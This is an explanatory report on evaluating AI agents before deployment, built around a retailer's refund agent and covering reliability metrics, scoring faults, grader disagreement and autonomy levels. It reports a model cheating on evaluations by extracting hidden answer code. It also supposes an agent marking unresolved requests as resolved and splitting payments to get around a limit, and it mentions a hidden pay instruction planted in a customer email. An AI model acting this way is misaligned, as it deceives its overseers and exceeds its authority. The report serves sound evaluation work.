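# Evaluating the benefits and risks of AI systems before deployment in different settings

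## What an assessment before deployment has to predict

An ex ante evaluation of an AI system is an assessment of its benefits and risks in a particular setting before it is deployed there. Every organisation that adopts an AI system makes one, even if it only watches a vendor's demonstration and forms an opinion. The organisation has to predict how the system will behave on its own work, with its customers and staff, and with permissions the system has not yet been given.

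Suppose a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month. Its staff read each request, look up the order, and pay or refuse. A vendor offers an AI agent that could do all of this. When the retailer decides whether to use it, it has the vendor's test scores, a price, and its own records of past requests. It does not know how often the agent will decide its own customers' requests correctly, because the vendor tested the agent on other requests. It also does not know whether customers will write differently once they notice that software is answering, or whether a few of them will find a wording that reliably gets the agent to pay. It can only guess how carefully staff will check the agent's work in the fourth month, when they are used to it being right. It has no records of the worst thing the agent might do.

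After launch, the retailer can track how the system performs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on general-purpose AI, uses "evaluation" for systematic assessments before or after deployment, and "post-deployment monitoring" for tracking a system in real use and fixing problems. Monitoring provides better data, but it comes too late for the initial decision about whether to launch, and it detects a wrong refund only after the retailer has paid it.

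Neither activity replaces the other. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) argues that evaluation before deployment is not enough by itself, partly because AI systems interact with outside data sources and other automated systems that an evaluator can barely observe, and partly because firms have an incentive to deploy quickly. Later evaluation, in turn, depends on deciding before launch what to record. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that information about exposure, failures and operating conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collected it from the start. If the retailer gets forty complaints in the first month but kept no count of the requests that the agent handled, it cannot tell whether they came from 400 requests or 9,000.

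Whether an assessment comes before deployment depends on the setting. A model may already have millions of users when the retailer first assesses it, but the assessment still comes before deployment because none of those users was sending it refund requests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) uses "deployment" in this sense, to mean the adoption of an AI tool in a user's own setting. By the same reasoning, if the agent's payment limit is raised a year later from $50 to $500, a new assessment is needed, even if the model has not changed.

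### A model, a system and a setting

A model is the trained program that turns an input, such as a customer's email, into an output, such as a reply. An AI system is the model together with its instructions, tools, permissions and human oversight. The system also includes the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a step, the scaffold carries it out and feeds back the result, and the model proposes the next step. A system that pursues a goal through a series of actions like this is an agent. For example, a refund agent reads the customer's email, finds the order in a database, checks whether the parcel came back, and issues a payment.

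Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition of an agent. For the retailer, it is better to keep oversight separate, because the same agent can run with a person approving every payment or with no oversight. Autonomy here means how far a system acts without a person approving or correcting its actions. The deployment context is everything besides the system that affects the outcome: the tasks, users, tools, permissions, oversight and stakes.

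Suppose the same version of a model is used in two deployments. In the first, it drafts replies and recommends decisions, a member of staff reads, corrects and sends each reply, and only staff can issue payments. In the second, the model can issue refunds of up to $200, and nobody reviews its decisions until the end of the month. In both, it misreads the return rules for sale items in 2% of requests, or 200 a month. In the first deployment, each misreading takes a minute to correct if staff notice it. In the second, the model wrongly grants or refuses refunds to 200 customers a month, and the errors continue for weeks before anyone reviews them. If a customer hides an instruction to pay in an email, the first system produces a strange draft, while the second might send the money.

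A test of the model alone would give both deployments the same score. Nobody can therefore say whether the model is safe to use for refunds without knowing what tools it has, whose approval it needs and how much money is involved.

Having a human in the first deployment does not by itself make it safe, though. Holmes and colleagues give the example of hiring software that ranks applicants. The ranking influences reviewers through its scores and through which applications they see first, and reviewers under time pressure may default to the top of the list. Refund staff who have to get through sixty drafts an hour are in much the same position. If they press "send" without reading, the first deployment works like the second, except that the retailer also pays staff to press the button.

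Settings also differ in how fully anyone can describe them in advance. In a closed environment, the evaluator can list the possible inputs, tools and other parties, and the list doesn't change. Suppose the retailer takes requests only through a form with 12 reasons for return, 4 payment methods and 3 classes of customer, and the system may answer only "pay", "refuse" or "pass to staff". The form allows 144 combinations, so a tester can try them all. An open environment changes over time, and nobody can list its inputs, tools and other parties in advance. The retailer's environment becomes open once the system can read free-text emails and photographs, follow links and write to couriers, some of whom may use their own agents to reply.

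In the open case, a test can cover only a sample of the possible uses. NTIA's *Uncertainty in Future Risks and Benefits*, part of the US telecommunications agency's work on openly released models, says that testing is useful for examining technical capabilities but cannot anticipate the many ways in which people will use a model. It names human creativity as a major driver of new effects. The retailer's customers are creative too, and some of them have a direct financial incentive to find new ways to use the system.

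### Capability, propensity, benefit and risk

Capability is what a system can do when it tries and is well equipped. Propensity is how often it behaves in a given way under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally draws the same distinction between what a system can do and what it "tends" to do. Organisations that adopt AI mostly see evidence of capability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes, citing earlier work, that capability evaluations help adopters assess whether a system can automate a particular task. Such an evaluation may show that the refund agent can apply the returns policy correctly, but not whether it will do so when a customer is angry or sad, or on the ninth message.

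In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) explain why measuring a system's capabilities cannot replace measuring its propensities. In the usual statistical model of test performance, the chance of success depends on ability minus difficulty, so more ability never lowers it. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they give each task a lower and an upper limit and model success as likely only when the system's propensity falls between the two. One of their items offers a choice of $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an overcautious system that picks the first option and a reckless one that picks the last both give up expected value, although the arithmetic is easy. In handling refunds, the corresponding propensity is willingness to give a customer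 the benefit of the doubt. A system with too little of it denies refunds to honest customers, while one with too much pays anyone who asks.

They raised and lowered these tendencies in six families of language models. Tendencies estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate, and capability and propensity together predicted it better than either did alone. The tasks were deliberately easy multiple-choice questions, so that lack of ability would not obscure the results, and one of the four tendencies was a preference for red over blue. This is decent evidence that the retailer needs to measure both capability and propensity, but it is not evidence about how any refund agent behaves.

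Benefit is the improvement over what the organisation would have had without the system, minus the cost of buying and running it. The improvement can include staff hours saved, quicker refunds and perhaps fewer mistakes. Risk, in the definition Bengio and colleagues use, combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm.

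The assessment has to count what customers lose as well as what the retailer loses. When the agent wrongly refuses a customer, the retailer's accounts show a saving, so an assessment that counts only the retailer's money will give a very high rating to an agent that refuses everybody.

Multiplying a failure's probability by its severity also hides whether the business could survive the failure and whether a trial would reveal it. For example, a retailer's agent might pay 100 undeserved refunds a month at $30 each, which costs $3,000. It might also have a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of exposing customers' payment details, which would cost $3 million. The expected harm from each failure is $3,000 a month, but the retailer can absorb the refunds indefinitely, while the leak might bankrupt it. A one-month trial would almost certainly reveal the wrong refunds but would have a 99.9% chance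 of showing no leak. If the true monthly chance of a leak were one in a hundred, the expected harm would be ten times as large, and the trial would still have a 99% chance of showing no leak.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a "set of triplets": what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. A retailer that writes down the triplets still lists the leak separately. It can then set a limit on the probability of severe harms it will accept, instead of offsetting them against saved wages.

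### Net benefit as a sum over tasks

The retailer wants to know the net benefit in its own context, c, at a chosen level of autonomy, a. Each kind of task contributes the expected gain minus the expected harm from one such task at that autonomy, multiplied by how often the task comes up in that context. The net benefit is the sum of these contributions.

NB(c, a) = Σₖ fₖ(c) × [gₖ(a) − hₖ(a)]

Here k indexes the kinds of task, f is the frequency, g is the gain and h is the harm. Gain and harm depend on the context as well as on autonomy. The formula omits the context for readability, but estimates of gain and harm from another context are only guesses about this one.

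The table below shows the sum for the retailer, using invented figures. Gains and harms are in dollars per request, compared with staff working alone. The harms include only ordinary mistakes, not the leak.

| Kind of request | Number a month | Agent drafts, staff decide (gain − harm) | Agent pays unattended (gain − harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine: item returned, receipt in order | 7,000 | 2.00 − 0.10 | 5.00 − 0.50 |
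| Disputed: damage, missing parcel | 2,500 | 2.00 − 0.50 | 5.00 − 4.00 |
| Irregular: altered receipt, serial claimant | 500 | 2.00 − 2.00 | 5.00 − 30.00 |
| Net benefit a month | 10,000 | $17,050 | $21,500 |

Unattended payment comes out ahead by $4,450, even though it loses $12,500 on irregular requests. The retailer could instead use different levels of autonomy for different requests. If the agent pays routine refunds unattended and only drafts the rest, the total rises to $35,250, assuming the requests are sorted correctly before the agent acts.

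There is as much reason to doubt the frequencies as the error rates. Suppose people learn that the agent is easy to fool, and 500 more irregular requests arrive each month. Unattended payment now yields $9,000, while drafting still yields $17,050. The agent performs as well as before, but deploying it changed the mix of requests, which nobody could have predicted by counting last year's emails.

Each term needs its own kind of evidence. Tests under varied conditions estimate g and h for each kind of task and show how much those estimates change with the wording, tools or instructions. Measuring autonomy establishes a, which in practice can drift from the project plan. Work on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, examines whether a vendor's figures for g and h apply in c. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluations before deployment often fail to predict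 behaviour in real use. Replaying past conversations with a new model exposes it to a realistic mix of tasks and so estimates the more common part of h. The rare and severe part of h needs separate methods because ordinary samples will usually contain no examples. Benefit studies estimate g relative to what staff achieve unaided. Pilots and staged release then measure f, g and h together in the real setting, starting where mistakes do little harm. The final decision sets a for each kind of task, within the limits imposed by the severe harms and the law.

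### The developer knows the model, the retailer knows the shop

No single party has all the information the assessment needs. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how it did in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues write that developers keep much of this undisclosed, some of it for legitimate commercial reasons. The retailer can ask for it and may get a summary.

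The developer doesn't know the setting. It has never seen this retailer's mix of requests, and it doesn't know that the warehouse records returns two days late or that staff quietly waive the 30-day limit for regular customers. No policy document mentions the waiver, so an agent that strictly follows the written policy will anger the customers the shop most wants to keep. Holmes and colleagues call such things tacit knowledge. They suggest that language models can extract a good deal from policies and logs, but that someone usually has to talk to the people involved to find out about informal workarounds, incentives and time pressure.

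They propose context specification, a procedure for putting that knowledge into a form evaluators can use. The organisation collects what matters to managers, users and the people affected, turns each concern into a defined property, and links that property to something observable. In their example, a publicly owned rail operator is considering software to screen job applicants. "Is this tool creating rework for my staff, or actually saving time?" becomes a question about productivity, and a worry about liability shifting to frontline workers becomes one about accountability. The results go into a short document called the context brief. It also lists which questions evaluators can answer from the model's outputs and which they can answer only by watching the system in use. For the retailer, "rework" might mean minutes of staff time per closed request, counting the requests that customers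 reopen. Evaluators can use a test on old emails to estimate how often the agent's decision matches the policy, but not how many customers will write back.

The rail operator example is hypothetical, so it shows how to frame the questions, but not whether doing so leads to better decisions. The argument for the procedure is that the alternative is weaker. Holmes and colleagues observe that many adopters have no evaluation staff and rely on whatever tests are available, which seldom address the questions they care about most. A vendor's claim that its agent gets 95% of refund decisions right has the same limitation until the retailer finds out which requests, tools and instructions were used in the test.

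## Measuring how performance varies with conditions

The vendor's 95% is an average measured under one set of conditions with one scoring rule. After launch, the conditions change every day. Customers word their emails differently, the order database times out, and someone in finance caps the running costs. The agent may also decide the same request differently from one day to the next. Before launch, the retailer can test each of these changes separately and measure how much the score changes.

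### Repeated runs

A language model picks each word partly at random, so an agent that receives the same email twice may take different steps and reach different decisions. Developers can reduce the randomness with a setting called temperature, but some variation remains even at zero, partly because busy servers do the arithmetic in a slightly different order. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems for agents to fix, using three models and two scaffolds. The score from a single pass varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. A vendor that announces a two-point improvement may therefore just have had a lucky run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites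 a power analysis showing that it takes about 9 runs to detect a real 2-point gain on this benchmark and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

Overall scores hide most of the variation between runs, because lucky and unlucky results on individual tasks cancel out. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can make whole programs run faster, reports three runs per task for eight agents, including ones built on Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. An agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs, while its score on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of coding agents five times with one model, GLM-5.1. The overall quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. A retailer could repeat its whole test, get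 nearly the same score, and not notice that the errors now affected different customers.

Suppose one agent has an 80% chance of deciding any given request correctly, independently each time. A second agent also averages 80%, but it always gets the same 80% of requests right and the other 20% wrong.

| Figure | 80% chance on every request | Always right on 80% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 80% | 80% |
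| Right at least once in five tries | 99.97% | 80% |
| Right on all five tries | 33% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row is a metric from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. The tester runs each task several times, takes the share of successful runs, p̂, and averages over all T tasks:

C_out = (1/T) × Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. It gets a request right at least once in five tries with probability 1 − 0.2⁵, and all five times with probability 0.8⁵. Researchers call these probabilities pass@5 and pass^5, and Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting such figures as optimistic and pessimistic bounds.

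Only the first row is needed to work out the number of mistakes in a month, which is about 2,000 out of 10,000 requests for each agent. But the second agent's mistakes are easier to deal with, because the retailer can find out what those requests have in common and send them to staff. Pass@5 is useful when somebody can pick the right answer out of five, as a programmer can by running tests on each one, but nobody does that for an agent that makes payments unattended. Pass^5 is useful for a customer who sends in five returns and expects all of them to go through, or for a retailer that has to treat identical claims the same way.

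For dishonest claims, the optimistic figure, the chance that at least one try succeeds, is the worrying one. If the first agent pays a bad claim 20% of the time and a refused claimant can resend it, the chance of being paid within five tries is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). That is a good reason to pass repeat claims to staff.

Five runs per task will expose inconsistency but won't measure it exactly. Runs often agree by chance, so the formula gives inconsistent agents too high a score. With five runs, the first agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36, and a coin toss would score 0.2. Repeats also leave less money for testing different requests. If the retailer can afford 1,000 test runs, 1,000 different requests give a better estimate of the average success rate than 200 requests run five times each, but only the repeats show whether the agent is consistent. The retailer could do some of both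 by running 800 requests once and another 40 five times each.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose. They started from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where good average performance is not enough to certify a system, and found four properties that engineers in those fields keep checking. These are consistency (the system behaves the same way each time), robustness (it copes with changed conditions), predictability (its confidence indicates when it is likely to fail) and safety (its failures do limited harm). Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

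| Metric | How to calculate it | A low score in refund work |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | (2p̂ − 1)², averaged over tasks | The agent pays a claim on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday |
| Resource consistency | e^(−v), where v averages standard deviation ÷ mean over cost, time and so on | One request costs 2 cents to process and an identical one costs a dollar |
| Robustness to faults, interface changes or rewording | Accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, capped at 1 | "Cancel my order" works and "end my order" doesn't |
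| Calibration | 1 − the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy | The agent is 90% confident and right 60% of the time |
| Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | The agent is as confident about its mistakes as about the rest |
| Brier score | 1 − the average of (confidence − outcome)², with outcome 1 or 0 | Either of the two problems above |
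| Safety | 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations) | The agent refunds far more than the customer paid |

The remaining metrics compare the mix and order of the agent's actions across runs. An auditor would care about these even when the final decisions are the same.

To measure calibration, the tester sorts N tasks into groups by the agent's stated confidence. For each group b, with n tasks in it, the tester compares average confidence, c̄, with the share the agent got right, ȳ:

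P_cal = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which requests to send to staff. Discrimination therefore needs its own metric. Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which overconfidence cost a company money. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, with no sign of doubt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline's policy ruled this out, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

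The robustness ratio measures robustness separately from accuracy, so an inaccurate agent can score well. An agent whose accuracy falls from 40% to 38% when customers reword their requests gets 0.95, the same as one whose accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. The retailer has to consider the ratio and the accuracy together.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because a good average could hide a rare disaster. Their safety score has a milder form of the same problem. It weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity, so an agent that makes a minor violation in 10% of tasks scores 0.975. One that leaks payment details in 1% of tasks scores higher, at 0.99, though the retailer would surely prefer the first agent.

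Reliability engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. This definition requires an agreed notion of failure and a known distribution of demands, and neither exists for an agent in an open environment. Rabanser and colleagues therefore present their metrics as working measurements that researchers can use while the formal theory is being developed.

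The team applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. In the airline part of tau-bench, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, faulty tools and altered interfaces. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the language model GPT-4o checked the transcripts for violations.

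### Wording, tool faults and interface changes

For the wording test, GPT-4o wrote five versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments but all the information intact. The effect varied widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that tau-bench allows only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a misreading, whereas an agent on the open web may start an entirely different search. If they are right, a refund agent that can only pay, refuse or pass a request to staff should be less affected by odd wording than one that also searches couriers' websites.

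In the tool test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent had made too many requests. The interface test renamed fields, changed "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM", and wrapped responses in an extra layer of formatting. Most models scored close to the maximum on both tests.

This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the test software in the published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about one injected fault in ten persists, so the agent sees a lasting failure on about 2% of calls. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what happens in practice, and leave out new versions of a tool or a reorganised database. The retailer should test something harsher, such as an order database that stays down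 for an hour. The agent then has to hold the request, because it can't check whether the customer bought anything.

Improving an agent's tools can also worsen its performance. In *cua-speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from 2–3 seconds to at most 28 milliseconds, and found that this could make agents slower overall. In one run, GPT-6 Astra opened a "Save As" window but received a screenshot taken before the window had appeared. It requested the next one 5.8 seconds later. A retailer that moves its agent to faster servers should repeat its tests, even if the model and instructions haven't changed.

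### What two years of new models changed

Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over 24 months and found that accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely improved on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably, and Claude models did best. Safety also improved, with recent leading models breaking far fewer rules on tau-bench. The most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund, which is a serious error for a retailer. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The authors suspect that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar actions each time but in a different order.

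Discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence scores separate the tasks it got right from those it got wrong, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. Even on tau-bench, most models' scores were no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. These results cast doubt on the popular plan of having the agent handle requests where its confidence score is high and pass the rest to staff. The retailer should assume that this plan fails until a test on its own requests shows otherwise.

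Reliability is worth measuring separately because two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can differ a great deal in reliability, as the 80% example shows. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, since an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but reply that current agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep building harder benchmarks.

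The reply is convincing for consistency when accuracy is 80%, but less so when accuracy is close to 100%. If the chance of success is the same on every request, an agent with 95% accuracy has an outcome consistency of 0.81 and gets all five tries right 77% of the time. At 99% accuracy, the figures are 0.96 and 95%. An agent could plausibly reach 99% on routine refunds long before it does on GAIA, and the retailer could then stop worrying about consistency for those requests. It would still have to worry about rewording and faults, because accuracy under normal conditions doesn't measure how well the agent handles either.

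The study has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold for each, and a different scaffold might give different results. Temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. With only 26 tau-bench tasks, a single task changes accuracy by almost 4 points. There is little comparable evidence on newer models. Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, and it scored 90.8% with a spread of 1.8 points. Individual results can still vary when the overall score is this stable. In *AgentLens*, half of the scenarios flipped even though overall scores were fairly stable.

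### Time and computing budget

An agent that runs out of time fails, even if it was about to succeed. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied this on Terminal-Bench, where agents complete technical tasks by typing commands. More than half of the failed attempts had hit the time limit, and for some scaffolds about 68% had. Much of the apparent difference in ability between scaffolds was a difference in speed. With GPT-5.4, two scaffolds differed by 20 percentage points under the standard limit, and the gap closed when the researchers allowed more time. With the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, a gap of 30 points shrank to 5.

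Whether speed matters to the retailer depends on how it receives requests. A customer in a live chat won't wait ten minutes, so the retailer should test with a short time limit. If the agent works through emails overnight, a short limit would only make the retailer reject a slow agent that does the job well.

More computing often improves results, but unevenly. Models process text in small pieces called tokens, and developers charge by the token, so testers usually express the computing budget in tokens or dollars. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, rose with both kinds of budget, but extra spending didn't meaningfully improve results on a network defense task. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit on Cybench but hardly improved when the limit was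 raised, probably because it was using the tokens on approaches that didn't work. Testers therefore can't conclude that a bigger budget would help just because a model often reaches its limit. They have to raise the budget and run the test again to find out.

Most developers now let users choose how much a model reasons before it acts. When Aggarwal and colleagues moved Gemini 3.8 Flash from low to medium effort, its OSWorld score stayed at 91.6%, while the average task time rose from 127 to 250 seconds and the cost roughly doubled. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder successor, the same change raised the score from 35.3% to 59.9%. High effort added another 0.2 points but took 49% more time and cost 72% more.

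Low effort can also be slower. An earlier model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took 492 seconds per task at low effort and 268 at medium, because at low effort it kept repeating actions that didn't work. More expensive models don't always get better results, either. On OSWorld, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched GPT-6 Astra's best score at $0.11 per task instead of $0.71. If refund requests cost as much as these tasks, handling 10,000 a month would cost $1,100 instead of $7,100.

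The retailer should therefore ask what time limit, effort setting and cost per request applied when the vendor measured its 95%. If the vendor tested at high effort but quotes a price for low effort, it didn't measure the 95% at the setting the retailer would be buying.

### The scoring rule

Sometimes a score changes even though the agent has done nothing differently. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. The estimate was difficult because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

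METR's standard method counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because few long tasks remained. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It instead relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

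The retailer's agent might similarly close difficult requests by marking them "resolved" without resolving them, which counts as success if the retailer scores it on closed requests. The retailer should count these cases as failures and record how often they happen, because an agent that games one target may well game another.

Mistakes in the scoring software can matter as much as the choice of rule. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, ran 4,320 simulated customer-service conversations on tau-bench. To work out the correct result, the benchmark's scoring function runs the reference solution in the same database that the agent used, and never restores the agent's version. This doesn't affect the benchmark's own software, which records the verdict immediately. But Chen's software checked the database again afterwards, so it compared the reference solution with itself.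 Correcting the error lowered the success rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's rate fell by between 24 and 34 points, and a different agent ranked first. A vendor whose software had the same error could report a 94% success rate without knowing it was wrong.

Chen also describes two checks that catch such faults with little effort. An agent that does nothing must fail the test, and the reference solution must pass it. The retailer can run both checks on any test software in an afternoon.

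Scoring faults can also make agents look worse than they are. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the logs of tau-bench's airline tasks and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused leading agents' pass^5 to be understated by nearly 50%. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the scoring software checked that the agent had left every byte of a database file unchanged, a requirement missing from the instructions. After repairs, some agents' scores rose by more than 10 points, and leaderboard positions shifted by up to three places.

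### Graders that disagree

A retailer's daily requests don't come with correct answers the way benchmark tasks do, so companies commonly have another language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent handled it properly. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) compared such a judge with three other ways of scoring the same 2,160 conversations about airline bookings and retail orders on tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. The first was the benchmark's own method, which compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The second gave the judge the company's policy document. The third was a simple check that uses no model and looks only at whether the agent changed the database when it shouldn't have, or failed to change it when it should have.

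The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it read the same conversation twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's method on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that failed under the benchmark's method. Testing only the judge's consistency would not have revealed this disagreement.

To find out which was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. Based on these labels, weighted to represent the full set, the judge's rate of wrongly passing conversations was 39.9%, and its rate of wrongly failing them was 1.8%. In 11 of the 120, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that the customer had no right to cancel. The simple check caught all 11, but the judge passed them all, with or without the policy document, apparently because the conversations ended politely. Without the policy,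 a judge built on a stronger model still passed 6 of them. With the policy, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

The agents and the main judge were GPT-4.1 models from 2025, so the exact rates are out of date. The two human graders, one of whom was Im, often disagreed about whether the agent had followed the policy. But the result casts some doubt on the safety gains that Rabanser and colleagues report, since these also depend on a language model judging customer-service transcripts. Their judge had a specific list of rules to check, which may have helped. If it also tended to pass polite conversations, newer agents might score better partly because they are more polite.

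The check is simple enough for the retailer to copy. Someone writes down in advance whether the agent should pay a refund for each request in the test set, and a short program compares this list with the agent's payments. Im's version ignores the content of the change, so an agent that refunds $300 instead of $30 would pass. The retailer should therefore add the correct amount to each entry in the list.

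## Measuring autonomy and how it changes in use

The retailer can use a test set to measure how often the agent decides wrongly, but how many wrong decisions reach a customer depends on the agent's autonomy, which the retailer mostly controls. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator has a lot if it runs all day unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's agents, treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment that depends on the model's behaviour, the product's design and how users supervise the agent.

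Permissions set the outer limit on what an agent can do. A refund agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone. But permissions can have gaps. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, points out that agents look for another route when someone denies a request, and that they can go beyond the task without violating any permission. An agent with a limit of $200 per payment might settle a $300 claim with two payments of $150. A limit on the total paid per order would prevent this.

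An agent's autonomy depends partly on which actions wait for approval and which ones staff can undo. Suppose a retailer's AI agent issues payments that leave the bank immediately. If the retailer instead holds all payments until 6 p.m. and someone checks the list at 5, the agent has the same model, tools and payment limit, but a person can stop mistaken payments before they go out. Staff can't take back an email to a customer, though, once the agent has sent it.

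Staff habits matter too, and no settings page shows whether people read the payments they approve.

### Two classifications of the refund agent

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, lists three ways to grade autonomy: by the tasks an agent can do, by the agent's role, or by the user's role. Feng and colleagues define five levels based on the user's role. The table applies them to refunds.

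| Level and user's role | What the user does | Refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and decides, and asks the agent for help | Staff handle the request and ask the agent to summarise the order |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work, and can edit the agent's part or take over | The agent drafts a decision, and staff rewrite it or handle the request themselves |
| 3. Consultant | Gives advice and preferences when the agent asks | The agent handles the request but asks staff whether a regular customer deserves an exception |
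| 4. Approver | Steps in when the agent is stuck or needs a signature | The agent pays up to $200 and asks staff to approve anything larger |
| 5. Observer | Reads the logs and can switch the agent off | The agent settles every request by itself |

The scheme is easy to use and requires the retailer to specify exactly what its staff will do. But it doesn't fit refunds well, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. Here that is the customer, and customers can't approve their own refunds, so the retailer has to treat its staff as the users.

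The other problem is that level 4 is very broad. It includes an agent that needs a signature for each of 10,000 payments and an agent that needs signatures for only 50 of them. Raising the payment limit from $50 to $500 doesn't change the level either, although a wrong payment could then cost up to ten times as much.

The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2025), a white paper for organisations that adopt agents, handles payment limits better because it separates autonomy from authority. Autonomy is how far the agent decides when and how to act, and authority is what it has permission to do, from read-only access to full administrative control. A higher payment limit therefore counts as more authority. The white paper also classifies agents by function, role (specialist or generalist), predictability, use case and environment. The refund agent is a specialist that works in a complex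 environment, with incomplete information and other parties. It is unpredictable in the white paper's sense because the same email can lead to different decisions.

Most of these scales are weak because they run from low to high without thresholds. In its worked example, the white paper rates a robot vacuum cleaner's environment as moderate. Larsen's (2025) summary of the white paper for the Forum, *How to build a strong foundation for AI agent evaluation and governance*, calls the same environment relatively simple. The difference matters little for a vacuum cleaner, but two managers could disagree in the same way about a refund agent. The white paper also gives a customer service agent that resolves queries from a company's knowledge base as an example of full autonomy, without addressing whether anyone reviews its answers.

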